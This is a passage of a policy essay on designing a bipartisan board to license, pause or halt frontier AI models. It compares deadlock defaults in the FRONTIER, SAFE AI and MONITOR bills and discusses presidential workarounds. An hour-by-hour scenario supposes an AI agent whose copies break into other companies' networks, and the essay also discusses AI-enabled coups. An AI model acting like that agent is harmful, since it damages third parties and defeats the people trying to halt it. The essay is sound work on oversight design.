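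A provisional order under the July bill would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The model would stay in use unless the Secretary issued an order, and any restriction would end if the Secretary took no further action. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these terms may have changed.

None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, uses a voting board. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest, with panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks. The panels would only advise an Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, on which private verifiers to license.

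Other bills also rely on a single department. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

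What happens when a deadline is missed can matter as much as who decides. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to finish evaluations on time. An understaffed evaluator would have much the same effect as a deadlocked board whose default is to allow release.

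In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a proposal closer to the FEC's rule, out of worry about the government itself. They warn that a small group with exclusive control of advanced AI could use it to seize power, and they recommend sharing access to frontier systems among several stakeholders and setting rules for how governments may use them. In a government-run AI project, this could mean requiring approval from people who answer to different institutions before anyone uses a powerful new system. This would not need a board either, and it would be stricter than requiring four votes out of six because each approver would have a veto.

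Some legislators have considered a government-run project. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would have officials draw up options for overseeing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to its text on Congress.wiki.

| Proposal | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, on release | A Commerce Department regulator | The model presumably stays unreleased |
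| SAFE AI Act, on release | The Commerce Secretary | A model that meets the standards presumably goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), on halting | The Commerce Secretary | The model stays in use |
| Kill switch bill | The Department of Homeland Security | The model stays in use |
| Blueprint with a CAISI deadline | CAISI evaluates but cannot block | The developer may release the model |
| Several approvals in a government-run project | People from different institutions | The system stays unused |

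### What would a 3–3 vote leave in place?

The table shows how a deadlock would affect four kinds of AI decision if Congress gave them to a six-member board modeled on the FEC.

| Motion before the board | After a 3–3 vote | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| License a new model | The public cannot use it | People it might have harmed, and competitors |
| Permit a large training run | The run does not start | Developers that already have strong models |
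| Halt a system in use | It keeps running | Its developer and its satisfied customers |
| Penalize a breach of the rules | The developer pays nothing | The developer, and others tempted to do the same |

The first row assumes a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act. If the board instead had to act to block a release, as the Commerce Secretary would under the SAFE AI Act, a 3–3 vote would allow the release. A sponsor who wanted a cautious board could therefore get a lax one by requiring a vote to block releases instead of a vote to approve them.

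If the board deadlocked over a license, the developer could keep running the model for its own research unless the law also covered internal use. Nobody outside the company would have access, which might be safer for the public in the short run but would also create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. The SAFE AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring tests before internal use.

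Training runs, the long computations that produce new models, are harder to judge. A developer that cannot start one may have expensive computers sitting idle, and a foreign competitor may go ahead. But the board would be voting before there was a finished model to test, so members would have to rely on forecasts and would probably disagree often. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could instead require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. If such a limit needed four votes, a deadlock would leave the developer free to train as fast as it liked.

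Someone also has to decide which training runs are large enough to need permission. The July FRONTIER bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it allowed the Under Secretary to raise this threshold but not to lower it. As developers find ways to get more from each operation, a fixed threshold may miss models as dangerous as those it covers. On an evenly divided board, three members could keep an outdated threshold by voting against every change.

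The FEC's rule would do the most damage when the board votes on whether to halt an AI system. Systems already in use can keep causing harm while the board argues, and the developer has no reason to hurry the discussion. FEC commissioners have a five-year limit for most cases, but a board dealing with a cyberattack might have only a day or two.

Penalties come closest to what the FEC does now, and a deadlock over them would have much the same effects as it does there. The effects would be smaller if others could enforce the law without the board's votes. The July FRONTIER bill would let the U.S. Attorney General and participating state attorneys general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting and verification rules. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims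 could presumably sue even if regulators did nothing.

### A halt order, hour by hour

Suppose a model works as an agent, carrying out computer tasks on its own for thousands of businesses. Some of its copies have begun breaking into other companies' networks, at a rate of about five an hour. The board needs four votes to halt the model. A private verifier monitors it, as the July FRONTIER bill would require for the largest developers.

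The table shows how the case would proceed under the FEC's rule and under an alternative that lets any three members order a 72-hour halt if the staff recommend one.

| Hour | What happens | Four votes needed for any halt | Three votes enough for 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier concludes that the danger is imminent | Running | Running |
| 6 | The verifier refers the case to the board | Running | Running |
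| 8 | The staff recommend a halt, and three members agree | Running | Halted |
| 14 | The developer says that a new filter has fixed the problem | Running | Halted |
| 18 | The board splits 3–3 on a longer halt, then 3–3 on closing the case | Running | Halted |
| 30 | Testers get past the filter, but a second vote fails 3–2 with one opponent absent | Running | Halted |
| 48 | The members reach a compromise | Running, but cut off from outside networks | Halted until an independent retest |

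Under the four-vote rule, the model breaks into another 200 networks between hours 8 and 48. This can happen even if every board member acts in good faith. The three opponents may believe the developer's account of the filter, or think that halting a tool that thousands of businesses depend on would do more harm.

The two compromises at hour 48 differ because the members bargain from different positions. When the model is running, opponents of a halt can wait, so supporters accept whatever limits they can get. When the model is off, the developer loses money every hour and its allies on the board want a quick agreement, so supporters of a halt can insist on a retest.

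Without a compromise, the temporary order would have expired at hour 80 and the model would have restarted. By then the three supporters would have had three days to find a fourth vote or ask a judge for more time.

The example also assumes that everyone moves quickly. The July FRONTIER bill would give a verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, so the board might not hear about it until the third day. FEC procedure allows 20 days for notifying the accused and getting an answer, and in that time the model could break into 2,400 networks. A board with emergency powers would need its own timetable even if it copied everything else from the FEC.

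A single official would be quicker. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could have issued a provisional order soon after hour 6, without waiting for the developer's answer if the danger was too urgent. The order could have lasted 45 days without anyone else's approval. This power is useful if the Secretary is right, but a Secretary who is wrong, or who wants to hurt a company that has offended the President, could keep a working product off the market for weeks unless the developer got it back sooner through a hearing or a court.

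### Rules that could keep a board working

Congress could reduce these problems by choosing a separate default outcome for each kind of decision, based on which mistake is easier to undo. Developers can restart a halted model, but once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall the copies other people make. A law could therefore require four votes before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, but let a 3–3 vote keep a short halt in force.

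The same test gives a less definite answer for training. A developer can stop a training run partway through, so letting one begin after a tied vote is less risky than releasing the result. The rules could still require four votes before the developer's own staff used the finished model, which would let the board test the model before making the more important decision. This would do little to prevent theft, since hackers might steal the model before that vote.

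For penalties, Congress could keep the four-vote rule and let other enforcers act. A company accused of breaking the rules should not lose millions of dollars because three members of one party dislike it. A month's delay in imposing a fine also harms the public less than a month's delay in stopping an attack.

Temporary orders by fewer members are the most useful exception for urgent cases, though whether they work depends on which members can issue them. Congress might let two members act if they came from different parties. This would help when other members were unreachable or their seats were empty, but not when the board split along party lines. Letting any three members act would solve that problem, but it would also allow one party to halt a company's product alone.

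That drawback is substantial, because many more false alarms would lead to a halt. Requiring a recommendation from the staff or an outside verifier should reduce the number of these halts, as long as the parties do not also control the staff or the verifier. The order should also expire quickly, and the same three members should not be able to renew it on the same evidence. The July FRONTIER bill requires a "fresh finding" for each renewal, which is a reasonable model, although a determined Secretary could make one every 90 days.

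If a developer may release its model whenever the board misses a deadline, three members can approve the model by stalling. But with no deadline, they can block a safe model indefinitely. The best answer may be to give the decision to someone else when the deadline passes, as Virginia did when its redistricting commission failed. A panel of judges would probably find an AI model harder to assess than a map, though, and would need technical experts whom neither party had chosen.

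Alternatively, a missed deadline could allow a limited release, for example to a few hundred vetted customers. The developer would get some benefit from its work, and the board would get more evidence. This would make no sense if the main danger were that a single customer might use the model to build a weapon.

Members should give their reasons when they vote. FEC commissioners have sometimes taken more than two years to explain a deadlock, and a developer with a halted model, or a hospital under attack, could not wait that long. Under the July FRONTIER bill, each emergency order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress would receive a copy. A board, unlike a single official, would also need an explanation from the members who blocked an order. The board might have to keep secret any technical details that would help attackers, but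 it could still publish the legal grounds and the votes.

Current practice shows why reasons matter. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not released a voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August. Developers cannot easily comply with standards they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is applying those standards evenly.

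The July bill provides court review mainly for developers. They could ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington. The summary describes no similar review for someone who thinks the Secretary should have halted a model but did not. This gap would matter much more on a four-vote board, because a deadlock produces no order to review. Congress could let the verifier or a state attorney general challenge a failed vote.

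FEC commissioners can often prevent judicial review by citing cost or priorities, but the statute could also deny board members that power. It could specify what the court should do if the members deadlock again after losing. Even a fast court would be too slow for the first day of an emergency, so temporary orders would still be necessary, though the court could correct them later.

### Would empty seats stop the board?

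If the board kept the FEC's four-member quorum, it could neither license new models nor halt existing ones when vacancies left it with fewer than four members. Developers waiting for licenses would probably press the President and the Senate to fill the seats, but developers whose products were already on sale would have less reason to do so.

The FEC has no equivalent of a developer waiting for a license, who would have reason to push for empty seats to be filled. Licensing could therefore protect a board from long vacancies better than any quorum clause, but it might also produce a rush to confirm anyone the industry found acceptable.

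Congress could lower the voting threshold as seats emptied, but the President could then gain control by filling only one party's seats. Congress could also give the board's emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary whenever the board lacked a quorum. Someone could then still stop a dangerous AI system, but this would reward a President for leaving seats empty, since the Secretary is the President's own appointee.

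A safer arrangement would let the remaining members issue only temporary halts and require a judge's approval to extend them. Members could also stay after their terms, as FEC commissioners do. That would not help if they resigned, so Congress might have party leaders choose a substitute for each seat in advance. The substitutes would have the same party loyalties as ordinary members, but they would keep the seats filled in an emergency.

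### Would AI disputes follow party lines?

Each party can block the FEC because commissioners decide cases about the parties' own campaigns. Members of an AI board would mostly decide cases about companies, and in 2026 disagreements over AI did not follow party lines. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the kill switch bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on another bill.

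The argument over state laws is better evidence than lists of sponsors because it shows who disagrees with whom. Maloy likes the SAFE AI Act partly because it lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards, and her Democratic cosponsor Jacobs agrees. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the July FRONTIER bill, which would have overridden some state laws. In a release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced that bill, Peters praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has made much the same complaint about state rules, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A board of these four politicians might well tie 2–2 on this question, with one Democrat and one Republican on each side.

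Public opinion gives politicians in both parties a reason to support some regulation. Hashim and colleagues describe a poll by their publication, Transformer, that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The overall result does not show that Republicans and Democrats agree about any particular model. In articles for the same series, Moran and Trahan each urged their own party to answer voters' worries, although Moran wanted safeguards that would still let the country move fast.

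If members divide mainly over caution and speed, balancing the board by party may not balance it on that question. All six members could favor rapid release, and the even party split would then offer no protection. Congress can easily limit each party to three seats because party membership is usually public. It would struggle to set a similar limit based on members' concern about catastrophic risk, since nominees could describe their views however they liked.

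Rules about money may be more practical. The July FRONTIER bill would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Congress could apply the same rule to board members and restrict the jobs they take after leaving the board. These rules would not remove every conflict. Irwin, in an article for Transformer, expects AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms. Party leaders who depended on that money might choose members the companies liked, and both blocs could then agree to leave the companies alone.

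AI politics also may not stay bipartisan. Obernolte introduced FRONTIER in July, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, named cosponsors from both parties. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. One Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act is weak evidence about the rest of the party. Legislators who sponsor bills together tend to be the most willing to cooperate, but party leaders would probably choose a board's members.

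The parties may also divide once a board's decisions help or embarrass a particular President. In June 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House jointly questioned the Commerce Department about restrictions on two AI models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes a similar complaint in August that came only from Democrats, a letter in which Warner and four other senators criticized the administration's "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards. Two letters are too few to establish a trend, but the FEC's 2023 deadlock over AI deepfakes shows that a dispute about AI can follow party lines.

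An AI board might therefore deadlock less often than the FEC at first. Congress would still have to plan for later appointees who had learned to vote as two blocs, because a deadlock on an AI board could do much more harm than a missed campaign finance violation.

### Could the President go around a blocked board?

Events in 2026 suggest that a President could. On June 2, an executive order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In response, Rep. Sam Liccardo and three colleagues asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to his office's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

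The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this and the administration's other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. Hashim similarly writes that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They are probably right that existing powers can delay a release. But those powers were not written for that purpose, and nobody outside the government could easily tell who was using them. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office named seven government bodies with a possible role, including the National Security Agency and the National Security Council, and asked which of them made the decisions.

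If a board deadlocked 3–3 over a dangerous model, a President could turn to the same powers. That might save lives, because someone could still act during an attack. It would also remove much of the protection the four-vote rule is supposed to give. The President's party could halt a company the other party favors without any of that party's votes, and could say the board's deadlock made this necessary.

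Congress could try to forbid such action. The July FRONTIER bill would have made its emergency orders the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause is sensible when one Secretary holds the power and can act in hours. If Congress applied it to an evenly divided board, three members could prevent the whole federal government from stopping a dangerous system on that ground.

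The clause would also be easier to evade than it looks, because it applies only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users, and a court would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine. A better compromise might let the Secretary halt a model for a few days when the board has deadlocked, and require a judge's permission to extend the halt. The President's side could act first but would have to produce evidence quickly.

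### When the government wants to use the AI

The FEC's rule makes the most sense when the officials in power would gain from the decision. A government with its own advanced AI could do more to its opponents than investigate their campaign finances. It might use the AI to search their communications, find weaknesses in their computers, or replace officials who would refuse an illegal order.

The 2026 bills focus mainly on private developers. The July FRONTIER text's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so its emergency power would not cover a government program that was dangerous but legal. Even if it did, the Commerce Secretary would be a poor check, since the President could fire the Secretary for objecting.

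Suppose instead that the government needed four votes on an evenly divided board to give a police or intelligence agency a new AI system for domestic use. After a 3–3 vote, the agency would keep the tools it already had. Some investigations would take longer, and a useful system might go unused. But the opposition would lose little from a deadlock and could use one to stop a clear abuse. A deadlock would protect the people with the least power over the decision, which it rarely does when the FEC deadlocks over a complaint.

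This arrangement would not suit every government use of AI. A military that needed a bipartisan vote before responding to a cyberattack could lose the conflict before the members voted. Congress could exempt urgent foreign defense, but a President might then describe a domestic operation as foreign defense. Both parties' members would need direct access to the AI system's records to check that claim. If they knew only what the President's officials told them, they could block new authorizations but might never learn that someone was using the system without one.
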